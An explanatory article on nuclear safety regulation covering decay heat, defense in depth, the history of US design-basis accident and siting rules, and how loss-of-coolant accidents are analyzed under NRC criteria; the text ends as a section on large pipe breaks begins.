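# Design-basis accidents and beyond-design-basis events in nuclear safety regulation

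## What can go wrong in a reactor and what a license must show

A design-basis accident is one that engineers postulate in advance and that a nuclear plant must withstand without endangering the public, such as a break in a cooling pipe or the ejection of a control rod from the core. Regulators license reactors against a fixed list of these accidents, and before a plant may run, its owner must show by calculation that the installed equipment would cope with them. Regulators call events that are more severe or less likely than those the design covers "beyond design basis." The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which followed an earthquake and a tsunami higher than the plant's defenses, was beyond design basis. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, a task it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975.

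### Heat that continues after shutdown

A power reactor splits uranium nuclei in a chain reaction, and water carries the heat away to make steam. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it, but the fuel continues to heat up because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and release energy as they decay. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this decay heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. The European Nuclear Society's *residual heat* gives about 5% for the first seconds. Such figures vary with the reactor's operating history and with when one starts to count.

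Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation in 1948 that shows the shape of the decline. It holds from about ten seconds to a hundred days after shutdown:

P(t) / P₀ = 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. For a reactor that ran for a year, the formula gives about 4% of P₀ after ten seconds, 1.1% after an hour, 0.5% after a day and 0.25% after a week. The decline is slow because the exponent is small, so waiting ten times as long reduces the first term by only 37%.

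A reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70 megawatts (7%) at the moment of shutdown. A day later it produces 10 megawatts (1%), enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. A large plant that sells 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about three times that in heat, so these amounts triple. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel is left dry and overheats within hours or days, depending on the reactor. An accident that substantially damages the core is called a severe accident. Used fuel also needs cooling, because a tonne of it still gives off about 2 kilowatts after three years, according to the European Nuclear Society.

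The heat also needs somewhere to go, and engineers call its final destination the ultimate heat sink. The NRC's *Ultimate Heat Sink*, a chapter of the manual its staff use to review applications, describes this as the source of cooling water that removes decay heat after a normal shutdown or an accident. The source may be an ocean, lake, river or man-made reservoir. In most operating plants, electric pumps move the water, but a reactor that has shut down generates no electricity. Two kinds of trouble therefore recur throughout the history of reactor safety. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a break or leak drains water from the reactor faster than the normal systems can replace it. In a station blackout, the plant loses both its outside power supply and its own emergency alternating-current power.

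### Safety functions and barriers

Safety engineers divide reactor safety into three functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining the radioactive material. *Basic Concepts of Nuclear Safety* lists them in that order, which is also roughly the order in which an operator would attend to them. Part 53, a set of US licensing rules that the NRC issued in March 2026 for reactors of any technology, ranks them by purpose. *§ 53.230 Safety functions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes limiting the release of radioactive material the primary function, which controlling the reaction and removing heat support. This ranking makes sense because an overheated core harms the public only if its radioactive material escapes.

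Four physical barriers separate the radioactive material in the fuel from the environment. The first is the ceramic fuel pellets, which hold most of the radioactive fragments. The second is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that enclose the pellets. The third is the reactor coolant pressure boundary, which consists of the vessel, pipes, pumps and valves that contain the pressurized cooling water. The fourth is the containment, the strong and nearly leak-tight building that surrounds the other three.

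The four barriers do not fail independently, so counting them can overstate the protection they provide. A large pipe break opens the pressure boundary at once. If emergency water then fails to arrive, decay heat bursts the cladding and later melts the pellets, leaving only the containment, which must withstand steam and heat from inside. One break and one failure to supply water have then breached three barriers. Much of safety analysis therefore concerns heat removal, although the purpose is confinement.

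### Defense in depth and the arithmetic of frequency

The general answer to such chains of failure is defense in depth. This means using successive, independent layers of protection so that no one failure leads to a release. The definition in the eCFR's *§ 53.020 Definitions* requires at least two independent and redundant layers and bars exclusive reliance on any single layer "no matter how robust". The stated purpose is to compensate for uncertainties. Engineers may have misjudged one layer without knowing it, and another layer protects against that mistake. The layers include procedures and people as well as physical barriers; the same definition mentions access controls and emergency response.

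Analysts express the likelihood of an accident as a frequency per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. These frequencies can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 2,500 attempts, and a blackout occurs once in 50,000 reactor-years (1/20 × 1/2,500, or 0.00002 per reactor-year). A blackout is therefore a remote possibility at any one plant, but 400 such plants would average one every 125 years.

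If both generators stand in the same basement, and in one out of every hundred losses of outside power the same storm also floods that basement, the blackout frequency rises to about once in 2,000 reactor-years, or once every five years across the 400 plants. Each generator is individually as reliable as before. The earlier estimate was too low by a factor of about 25 because it treated their failures as independent, when one flood could disable both.

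A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does this kind of calculation systematically for all the accident sequences that the analysts can identify. The sum of the frequencies of the sequences that damage the core is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. This estimate depends on every assumption about independence made in the calculation, and it does not include the risk from sequences that the analysts left out.

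### The application and those who judge it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States and set up a two-step licensing process, in which a company first obtains a construction permit and then, once the plant is built, an operating license. A newer route combines the two. The central document at both steps is the safety analysis report. Section 50.34 of the regulations (eCFR) requires the preliminary version to describe the site and proposed design, state the design bases, and analyze the margins of safety both in normal operation and during disturbances expected in the plant's life. It must also assess whether the equipment can prevent accidents and limit their consequences. The final version updates this information and adds operating limits, emergency plans, training, and evidence that the company has resolved the safety questions left open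 when construction began.

One calculation in the report must meet a numerical dose limit. For a power reactor application filed since January 1997, the applicant must assume that radioactive material has escaped from the core into the containment, then calculate how much would leak from the building at the leak rate that tests can demonstrate and where the local weather would carry it. A person at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone in which the plant's owner controls all activity, must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem is about eighty times what a US resident receives from natural sources in a year. The same limit applies at the outer edge of a wider, thinly populated zone for the whole time the cloud takes to pass. The applicant must assume this release even if it has a strong case that the core would stay intact, so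 the calculation tests the containment and the site more than the cooling systems.

For the license as a whole, the regulator must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, a standard with no fixed probability attached. The standard grew out of the uncertainty of the 1950s. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that the AEC did not insist on final technical data before construction. It issued a permit if the application gave reasonable assurance that the company could build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Officials knew that building first and settling some safety questions afterwards was open to dispute, but they saw no alternative if nuclear power was to develop quickly. In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside experts,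 told Congress that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

The AEC's commissioners at first made this judgment themselves, after receiving recommendations from the agency's regulatory staff and from McCullough's panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, both of which reviewed the application. Later the Commission delegated the task to licensing boards and kept the power to review their rulings. The commissioners did not always follow the advice they received. When a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie in Michigan, the AEC granted the permit despite the committee's reservations. The law had charged the agency with promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, and Walker and Wellock conclude that the goal of promotion could influence its judgment on safety. The standard of reasonable assurance has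 lasted. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that an NRC proposal of July 2026 to rewrite much of the licensing code would still base safety findings on it.

### Choosing accidents, and what lies beyond them

A nuclear plant can fail in more ways than an applicant could analyze in a safety analysis report or a reviewer could check. A pipe can break at any weld, by any amount, at full power or during refueling, with any combination of other equipment out of order. Regulators therefore pick a limited number of accidents, severe enough of their kind that a plant able to survive them should also survive many lesser ones. Their choices came more from history than from deduction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives typical examples: rupture of the largest pipe attached to the reactor vessel, ejection of a control rod, and sudden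 seizure of the largest pump that circulates water through the core. Milder disturbances, which engineers call transients, have stricter limits. No transient should push the pressure in the vessel and its piping above 110% of the design value.

The design basis is a set of requirements on equipment. The eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* describes it as the functions that a structure, system or component must perform, together with the values its designers chose as bounds, such as a flood height or a ground acceleration. Designers may take those values from accepted engineering practice or derive them by analyzing a postulated accident. A design-basis accident is one of these postulated accidents. The NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* describes it as an accident that the plant must withstand without losing the systems needed for public health and safety.

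"Design-basis event" is the wider and more troublesome term. The US rules use it to identify safety-related equipment, which must keep working during and after such events and meet the strictest quality requirements. A great deal of money depends on which equipment falls into that category. Yet section 50.2 uses the term without defining it, as the NRC acknowledged in its 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would add a definition. In the meantime, applicants have taken their events from the staff's review manual, which the NRC wrote with large water-cooled reactors in mind.

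A beyond-design-basis event is more severe or less likely than the events the design covers. The NRC's glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies the term to accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they were judged too unlikely. It adds that analysts still study these sequences to learn what a design can withstand. The definition therefore depends on a judgment of likelihood, which can be mistaken.

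The regulations can also exclude an event for reasons other than improbability. Section 50.13 does not require an applicant to provide design features specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States. This exclusion is based on who is responsible for defending against such an attack, so it would apply even if one were likely.

Station blackout disproves the second reading. The definitions in section 50.2 label it a "non-design basis accident" and also set requirements for a backup power source. The source must be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the normal and emergency supplies, be available in time, and be able to run every system needed to bring the plant to safe shutdown and keep it there. A separate rule covers the case in which the control rods fail to enter the core when a disturbance requires them to. Since Fukushima, the regulations have also included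 a section listed in the NRC's *Part Index* as "Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events".

Events beyond the design basis are treated less strictly than design-basis accidents. For a design-basis accident, the applicant must rely on safety-related equipment and make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The NRC explains in the 2026 proposal that experience has shown less demanding requirements to be adequate for blackouts and failed control rods. Other events beyond the design basis have no rule of their own, so protection against them depends on whatever margin the plant has. The term "beyond design basis" therefore describes how the designers treated an event, and finding out whether anyone has prepared for it requires checking the particular rules and the particular plant.

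A severe accident is defined by its outcome, which is serious damage to the core. A blackout that ends before the cooling water boils away is beyond the design basis, but it is not a severe accident because the core is unharmed. A small leak is a standard design-basis accident, but the core can melt if the emergency pumps fail or if an operator misreads the instruments and switches the pumps off.

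## From the maximum credible accident to the design-basis accident

In the 1950s, US regulators judged a reactor mainly against one postulated accident, called the maximum credible accident. Parillo (2019), an NRC engineer, describes it in *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other that seemed believable during the plant's lifetime. An applicant identified this accident, then calculated that people living nearby would not be seriously injured. Every other believable accident would expose them to no more radiation, so the applicant could treat those accidents as covered. The argument holds only if the analysts have ranked the accidents correctly and anything worse than the maximum is too improbable to matter.

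### From distance to containment

The AEC's first reactors had no containment buildings, so the public's main protection was distance. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, give a formula that the agency's safety advisers had worked out by 1948. The advisers assumed that half of the radioactive fragments in the core escaped in a cloud, and they set the radius of the zone closed to residents at

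R = 0.01 × √P

where R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A person at the edge would still receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill. A 10-megawatt reactor needed a radius of one mile. A plant selling 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and so producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat, needed 17 miles.

Utilities wanted to build reactors near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive. General Electric's designers provided an alternative to remote sites when they enclosed a submarine test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Almost every later US power reactor had a containment structure, which designers could offer as a substitute for distance from towns. To judge whether the substitute was adequate, regulators needed to know what the building had to contain. Mazuzan and Walker explain that only sites hundreds of miles from any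 town would pass if regulators considered the worst conceivable accident, while any site would pass if they assumed that designers had foreseen everything and that every safeguard would work. The worst "credible" accident was a middle course.

For early research reactors, the likely candidate for the maximum credible accident was a sudden surge of power after a careless change to the core. Commercial designs limited how fast power could rise, and *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a short history of the period, describes how the loss-of-coolant accident replaced the power surge. By about 1960 the AEC's staff and advisers were looking for the single equipment failure or operator error that would release the most radioactive material. For water-cooled reactors, they chose the complete rupture of a large pipe. The water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and part of the radioactive material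 would enter the containment. The two inner barriers, the cladding and the piping, would have failed, but the analysts assumed that the containment would hold.

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory completed WASH-740, a study of reactor accidents. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, had requested it while preparing a law on accident liability. Brookhaven estimated that a loss of coolant combined with failure of both emergency cooling and containment could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC replied that such an accident was exceedingly improbable, on the order of one in a million per reactor-year. It based this figure on a poll of experts and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

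An attempt to update the study in 1964–65 made the difficulty clearer. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse. The AEC then commissioned Planning Research Corporation to calculate the probability of a major accident. Operating data were scarce, and the company could show only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow two a year. A second method, which combined failure data with judgment, gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Even the highest estimate in that range was 200,000 times lower than the limit from the first method. AEC officials therefore had no agreed way to measure the difference between the accidents they called credible and those they called incredible. The AEC did not publish the update.

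### The siting rule of 1962

Applicants in the 1950s proposed their own maximum credible accidents and their own acceptable doses. The applicant for a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, estimated that someone who stood at the plant boundary for eight hours would receive a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought this too high to serve as a standard, but accepted the site in 1958 with conditions on the containment and the purchase of more land. A 1959 internal AEC report, which Parillo reproduces, acknowledged complaints about this "subjective manner of arriving at judgment on site suitability". Congress increased its pressure on the agency after it rejected a site at Jamestown, New York, and city officials protested that it had changed its requirements after talks began.

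Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards evaluation staff, drafted a standard calculation. It assumed that the core melted and released all of its noble gases, half of its halogens (which include iodine) and 1% of its solids into the containment. Mazuzan and Walker put this release at nearly 16% of the core's radioactive fission products. The calculation also assumed that the containment leaked 0.1% of its contents a day and that the wind carried the leakage toward the public. The applicant used the resulting doses to work out three distances. The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person at its outer edge would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours. The same limits applied at the outer edge of the surrounding "low population zone", but over the whole accident. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at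 least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone.

The assumption that the containment stayed intact mattered far more than any other. A building that leaks 0.1% a day loses about 0.008% of its contents in two hours. If half of the core's iodine were in the air inside, about one part in 24,000 of the core's iodine would escape in that time. Beck's staff also considered a breached containment that released a quarter of the halogens at once, a fraction about 6,000 times as large.

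They used this second case to help justify the distance from towns. One objective in the AEC's 1961 proposal was that even an accident too severe to count as credible should not cause a "catastrophic" number of deaths. Several commenters disliked the wording, and the agency left it out of the final rule. It still required distance from large towns to protect against accidents worse than the postulated maximum, which it called "conceivable, although highly improbable".

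The whole-body dose limit of 25 rem came from a National Committee on Radiation Protection recommendation on what a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime in an emergency, but no comparable recommendation existed for the thyroid. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that occupational standards allowed the thyroid six times the whole-body dose, which implied a thyroid limit of 150 rem. The AEC kept its limit of 300 rem. It regarded both limits as reference values for comparing sites, not as acceptable doses for the public.

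The calculation also agreed closely with decisions the AEC had already made. For Commonwealth Edison's Dresden reactor in Illinois, it gave an exclusion radius of half a mile, exactly what the plant had. The 1948 formula would have required almost eight miles. At Indian Point, north of New York City, the calculated radius was 0.48 miles and the actual one 0.3, but the staff excused the shortfall because the reactor had a double containment. This agreement made the rule easy to adopt, but did not show that the earlier decisions had been safe.

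The advisory committee resisted turning Beck's draft into a regulation. Its chairman, Leslie Silverman, wrote that experiments could not establish the accuracy of the numbers, and the committee feared that printing them would give the public a false impression of certainty. Under a compromise in early 1961, the text became a guide rather than a firm rule, and the drafters removed the phrase "maximum credible accident" but kept the radioactive release it stood for. Industry objected to a sample calculation in the regulation, so the AEC moved it to a separate technical report, TID-14844. The commissioners approved the criteria in March 1962 as Part 100 of the agency's regulations.

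### The rupture that stayed off the list

The largest omission was the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. If it burst, it could disable the safety systems and drain all the cooling water at once. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), reactor experts in 1963 considered a gross failure of the vessel "beyond credibility" and designed no safeguards against it. They relied on the good record of conventional boilers and pressure vessels and on a new code for nuclear vessels from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

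In April 1965 C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the advisory committee, questioned whether the good record of conventional vessels applied to reactor vessels. Conventional vessels had performed well partly because their owners inspected them regularly and repaired flaws. Reactor vessels had no such inspections, and researchers had only recently begun to study how radiation changed their steel. When Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second, much larger reactor at Dresden, David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, asked what would happen if the vessel failed. A General Electric representative answered that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

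The committee approved the reactor, whose site was fairly remote, and wrote to the AEC's chairman in November 1965. It still thought a rupture very unlikely, but it asked for better fabrication and inspection, and for designs that would keep the core cooled and trap most of the radioactive material if the vessel broke. Industry officials were indignant. One asked where such precautions would stop, and a spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, believed that the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero".

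The AEC acted on the first request, issuing detailed guidelines on fabrication and inspection in 1967, and the engineering society later adopted several of them. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied that vessels had improved, but it saw less progress on designs that could survive a rupture. Regulators continued to exclude vessel rupture because better manufacture and inspection had made it less likely. The exclusion was defensible, but it depended on the quality of the work and on continued inspection for cracks.

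### When a melted core could breach the containment

A second doubt, about whether containment would hold after a meltdown, became central to the siting debate in the summer of 1966, when the committee reviewed a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point. Experts had trusted the containment of small reactors to hold even if melted fuel broke through the vessel. But the new cores produced much more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might now burn through the concrete floor, a sequence that engineers jokingly called the "China syndrome." The fuel might also cause a steam explosion if it met water, or release gases that could explode.

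Regulators had assumed that a pipe break could melt the core but that the containment would hold. If melting could destroy the containment, a single break followed by a failure of emergency cooling could lead to the kind of release described in WASH-740. Regulators now had to prevent the core from melting, because they could no longer rely on the containment to limit the consequences.

Neither manufacturer had a proven way to stop a melted core. General Electric added a system to flood the core with water. Westinghouse offered improved emergency cooling and a water-cooled "core catcher" below the vessel, though it did not regard the catcher as its main protection. The committee accepted both plants but drafted a letter calling for a vigorous program to develop reactors that could survive a melted core even if emergency cooling failed, with results within two years. In September 1966 the AEC's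 commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back and proposed a task force instead. They feared the public would misunderstand the letter, especially as Indian Point already faced local opposition.

On October 5, 1966, while the task force was being organized, two pieces of zirconium came loose at the Enrico Fermi plant, the fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie that the AEC had approved despite its advisers' reservations. They blocked the flow of coolant, and two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Designers had installed the metal to spread out molten fuel in an accident, but the company had not shown it on the construction drawings. No serious release followed, and the plant differed too much from water-cooled reactors for the accident to change the debate greatly, but a safety feature had caused an accident that nobody had anticipated.

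William Ergen of Oak Ridge chaired the task force, which had six members from industry and five from AEC-funded national laboratories and research institutions. Their report appeared in October 1967, about ten months late. It described what would happen if the largest cooling pipe broke completely, with water pouring from both ends, and emergency cooling failed. Penetration of the containment seemed likely within a few hours to a few days. The report stated that knowledge of the process was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that existing containments would hold.

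The task force still expressed confidence in emergency cooling. It recommended more research on those systems and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves, but only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on surviving a melted core. Ergen and a minority had considered dissenting because many of the conclusions were judgments rather than established facts. The advisory committee complained that the report had largely avoided the question that prompted it. In its press release, the AEC mentioned the report's value but not its findings.

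Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge, later described the change in a passage that Wellock quotes. Engineers had previously counted on containment in every case, so they could claim that even the worst accident would cause no widespread damage. Afterwards they had to concede that a severe accident was possible and argue that its probability was very small. The AEC made this concession without a reliable estimate of that probability.

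Its draft design criteria changed accordingly. A 1965 version required the containment to remain unbreached even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 version required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure. It also extended the single-failure criterion to electric power and to the systems that cool the core and the containment. Under this criterion, a safety function must still work if any one component fails.

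The maximum credible accident had by then split into two calculations, both still used in licensing. In one, a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling must keep the core from melting. In the other, the site and containment must cope with radioactive material from a core that has substantially melted. Each plant's safety analysis still includes what the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* calls a "hypothetical design-basis accident" of this second kind. The two calculations do not describe one consistent accident. The second assumes the radioactive release from a melted core but leaves out the damage the molten fuel would do to the building.

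### Emergency cooling under challenge

The AEC had now made public safety depend on cooling equipment that nobody had tested in a real reactor accident. Its main experiment, in which researchers would deliberately deprive a small reactor in Idaho of coolant, fell years behind schedule. Walker blames the contractor's poor management, a redesign, strict quality requirements, tight budgets and the agency's preference for spending on breeder reactors.

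In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The tests showed that the methods used to predict the performance of emergency cooling had missed something important. They did not prove that it would fail in a commercial plant, where water would have had other routes to the core because there were two to four cooling loops instead of the model's one.

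Other experiments at Oak Ridge indicated that overheated fuel cladding could swell more than manufacturers had claimed and become brittle at lower temperatures. The AEC tried to keep both sets of results inside the agency, but members of the Joint Committee heard about the problem while visiting Idaho, and the *Washington Post* reported it in May 1971. A month later the agency issued interim criteria, including a limit on cladding temperature, before its own technical task force had finished its work. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. More than fifty applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, and congressional hearings were about to begin.

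The Union of Concerned Scientists, a young group that had recently turned to environmental questions, called emergency cooling "likely to fail" and demanded a halt to new operating licenses. Some specialists had narrower doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff questioned whether the temperature limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. In December 1971 the licensing board for the second Indian Point reactor said it lacked enough information to grant an operating license.

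The AEC opened public hearings on the criteria in January 1972. Opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and Wellock reports that the agency came across as a promoter of nuclear power with little commitment to safety. At the end of 1973, after further dispute, the AEC issued final criteria that lowered the temperature limit and specified how to calculate whether a plant met it. Walker judges that the technical problems eventually proved solvable, given time and money. But the hearings had shown the public how much of the case for safety depended on computer models with limited experimental support.

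### Why the AEC wanted fixed accidents, and who objected

The AEC had practical reasons for specifying accidents in advance. It had little operating experience and no credible way to calculate overall risk, yet utilities were ordering reactors quickly. In 1965 an outside review panel advised it that with written criteria, manufacturers would know what to expect, staff reviews would be simpler and public hearings would have a framework. The panel also hoped the criteria would limit "harassment by intervenors" on irrelevant grounds. Beck defended even somewhat arbitrary numbers, arguing that an applicant who thought them too strict would do the research needed to prove it.

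Some objections came from the companies that would have benefited from predictability. Philip Sporn, a utility executive, warned in 1959 that any standard, however broad, would be hard to change later. Reactor manufacturers and utilities wanted more credit for safety equipment and less emphasis on distance. The advisory committee, by contrast, worried that fixed assumptions could leave dangerous possibilities unexamined in the applications it reviewed in the 1960s.

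By 1967 some engineers were questioning the method itself. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, considered the choice of design-basis accidents arbitrary and proposed weighing a whole range of accidents by likelihood and consequence. General Electric also favored using probabilities, but it had a commercial interest because it wanted the AEC to relax containment requirements in return for more reliable cooling. Beck rejected that exchange, arguing that safety needed independent lines of defense of different kinds. Separately, General Electric argued that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could develop into serious ones.

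## How a design-basis accident is analyzed

US regulators once judged a reactor against a single maximum credible accident. They now use a list of events in Chapter 15 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, a manual for agency staff that dates from 1975. The manual is not legally binding, but an applicant who departs from it must identify the differences and show that the alternative complies with the regulations.

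### The events on the list

The chapter's introduction in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) divides about thirty example events into two classes. Anticipated operational occurrences are disturbances that the staff expect at least once in a plant's life, such as a loss of outside power, a control rod withdrawn by mistake or a single operator error. Postulated accidents, such as the complete rupture of the largest cooling pipe, are not expected at any given plant. Design-basis accidents belong to the second class, and engineers use them to size the safety equipment.

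The staff also group events by their effect on the plant. There are seven families:

| Effect on the plant | Example | Class of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Steam system removes too much heat | Rupture of a main steam pipe | Postulated accident |
| Steam system removes too little heat | Turbine shuts down suddenly | Anticipated occurrence |
| Less water flows through the core | A coolant pump seizes | Postulated accident |
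| Chain reaction speeds up or becomes uneven | Ejection of a control rod | Postulated accident |
| Too much water enters the reactor | Emergency injection starts by mistake | Anticipated occurrence |
| Water escapes from the reactor | Rupture of the largest cooling pipe | Postulated accident |
| Radioactive material escapes from other equipment | Damage to used fuel during handling | Postulated accident |

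Grouping lets analysts compare similar events and study only the worst of each kind in detail. One event may need several calculations. When a turbine shuts down, for example, one set of starting conditions produces the highest pressure in the reactor, and another brings the fuel closest to overheating. Applicants often argue that a milder event needs no calculation of its own because a worse one "bounds" it. Reviewers accept this readily for two anticipated occurrences in the same family, but require more justification for comparing an occurrence in one family with an accident in another.

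The two classes have different limits because the NRC wants every event on the list to carry about the same risk, which it defines as frequency multiplied by consequence, so rarer events may do more harm. In an anticipated occurrence, the fuel cladding must stay intact. For pressurized water reactors, the applicant must show, with 95% confidence, a 95% probability that no insulating film of steam forms on the fuel. The occurrence also must not lead to an accident without another, independent failure. A postulated accident may cause some fuel to fail and leave the plant unable to run again, but radiation doses outside the plant must stay within the siting limits, and the accident must not disable the equipment needed to control it.

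The list grew largely from experience. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Course*, a 2002 training text, recounts that reviewers first considered tornadoes for a plant in Arkansas and hurricanes for one in Florida, then applied the same questions to other plants. A draft revision of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023) would have reviewers check that the applicant has searched systematically for events that could start an accident at its plant. The list may become less fixed. Under its 2026 licensing proposal, the NRC would stop requiring every applicant to analyze the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and would let applicants propose a different accident to test how the design controls the chain reaction.

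### What analysts may count on

Each calculation starts from an unfavorable state that the plant's operating limits permit. Analysts allow for instrument errors and for the longest expected delay before each safety system acts. They may count only on safety-related equipment to limit the damage. For instance, the ordinary pumps that feed the steam generators might well keep running, but analysts normally don't rely on them. Reviewers can allow exceptions, such as for equipment that serves as a backup, if the applicant justifies them.

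In *Large and Small Break LOCA Analysis/Result*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Todreas (2006) lists further assumptions for a large pipe break. Outside power fails as the pipe breaks and returns only after several days. The operators take no corrective action for the first ten minutes, so the emergency systems must start automatically.

The assumption about outside power has a precedent in a tornado that disabled all five power lines to the first Dresden reactor, which had no emergency alternating-current supply of its own. According to the NRC course, regulators afterwards came to expect a small diesel generator at each plant, then a larger one, then more than one. In 1966 they extended the requirement for duplicate on-site power to emergency core cooling, which needed still larger diesels.

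Under the single-failure criterion, analysts must also assume that one more piece of equipment fails, and they must choose the failure that does the most harm. If one emergency pump can cool the core, the plant needs at least two. If both pumps depend on the same diesel generator, the plant also needs a second generator, because a single failure would otherwise stop both pumps. Designers therefore build separate "trains", each with its own pump, valves and power supply. The 2007 manual applies the criterion to "active" components, such as pumps and valves, which must move or switch to do their job. Designers have had more freedom to assume that passive components, such as pipes and tanks, will work.

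### Five limits for emergency cooling

For a loss-of-coolant accident, the plant must also meet five limits in section 50.46 of the regulations, the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

1. The cladding must not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C) at its hottest point.
2. Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's original thickness.
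3. The reaction between cladding and steam or water must not generate more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
5. After the initial cooling succeeds, the core must stay at an acceptably low temperature, and the plant must go on removing decay heat for as long as the radioactivity requires.

The first three limits follow from the chemistry of zirconium, the main metal in the cladding. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, which makes the metal brittle and releases hydrogen and heat. In normal operation the cladding is at about 350°C. According to Todreas's lecture, the reaction may produce more heat than radioactive decay does at 1,450–1,500°C. Somewhat above that, the reaction may sustain itself unless water covers the metal. The cladding melts at about 1,900°C. The limit of 1,204°C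 is about 250°C below the temperature at which the reaction could become the larger source of heat.

*Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for the fourth requirement, which is to keep the core in a coolable shape. Engineers can calculate a temperature more easily than they can predict how thousands of brittle tubes will behave when cold water reaches them.

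An applicant can calculate these quantities in two ways. The older way, known as Appendix K, is set out in the eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models*. It prescribes about 40 features of the calculation, by the NRC staff's count. Analysts normally start with the reactor at 102% of its licensed power. They then take the fission-product decay heat for a reactor that has been running for an infinite time and multiply it by 1.2. If a 3,000-megawatt core would really be giving off 33 megawatts one hour after shutdown, they must assume at least 40. They must also analyze a range of break sizes and find the combination of break, power distribution and single failure that gives the worst result.

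Such rules made up for poor knowledge of what happens in a reactor losing its coolant. Experiments later improved that knowledge, and in 1988 the NRC began to allow realistic calculations as well. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* explains that applicants who use such calculations must account for the remaining uncertainty in data and models. Section 50.46 requires a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits, but does not give a number.

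### The largest pipe breaks

The standard example is a pipe break in a pressurized water reactor, where high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid. The water absorbs heat in the core, releases it in steam generators and returns to the reactor vessel through pipes called cold legs. Analysts assume that one cold leg breaks completely and instantly, and that water pours from both ends. They usually choose a cold leg because a break there creates the most severe conditions. Most of the timings below come from *System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology* (Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011), which simulated breaks of many sizes in a three-loop plant.

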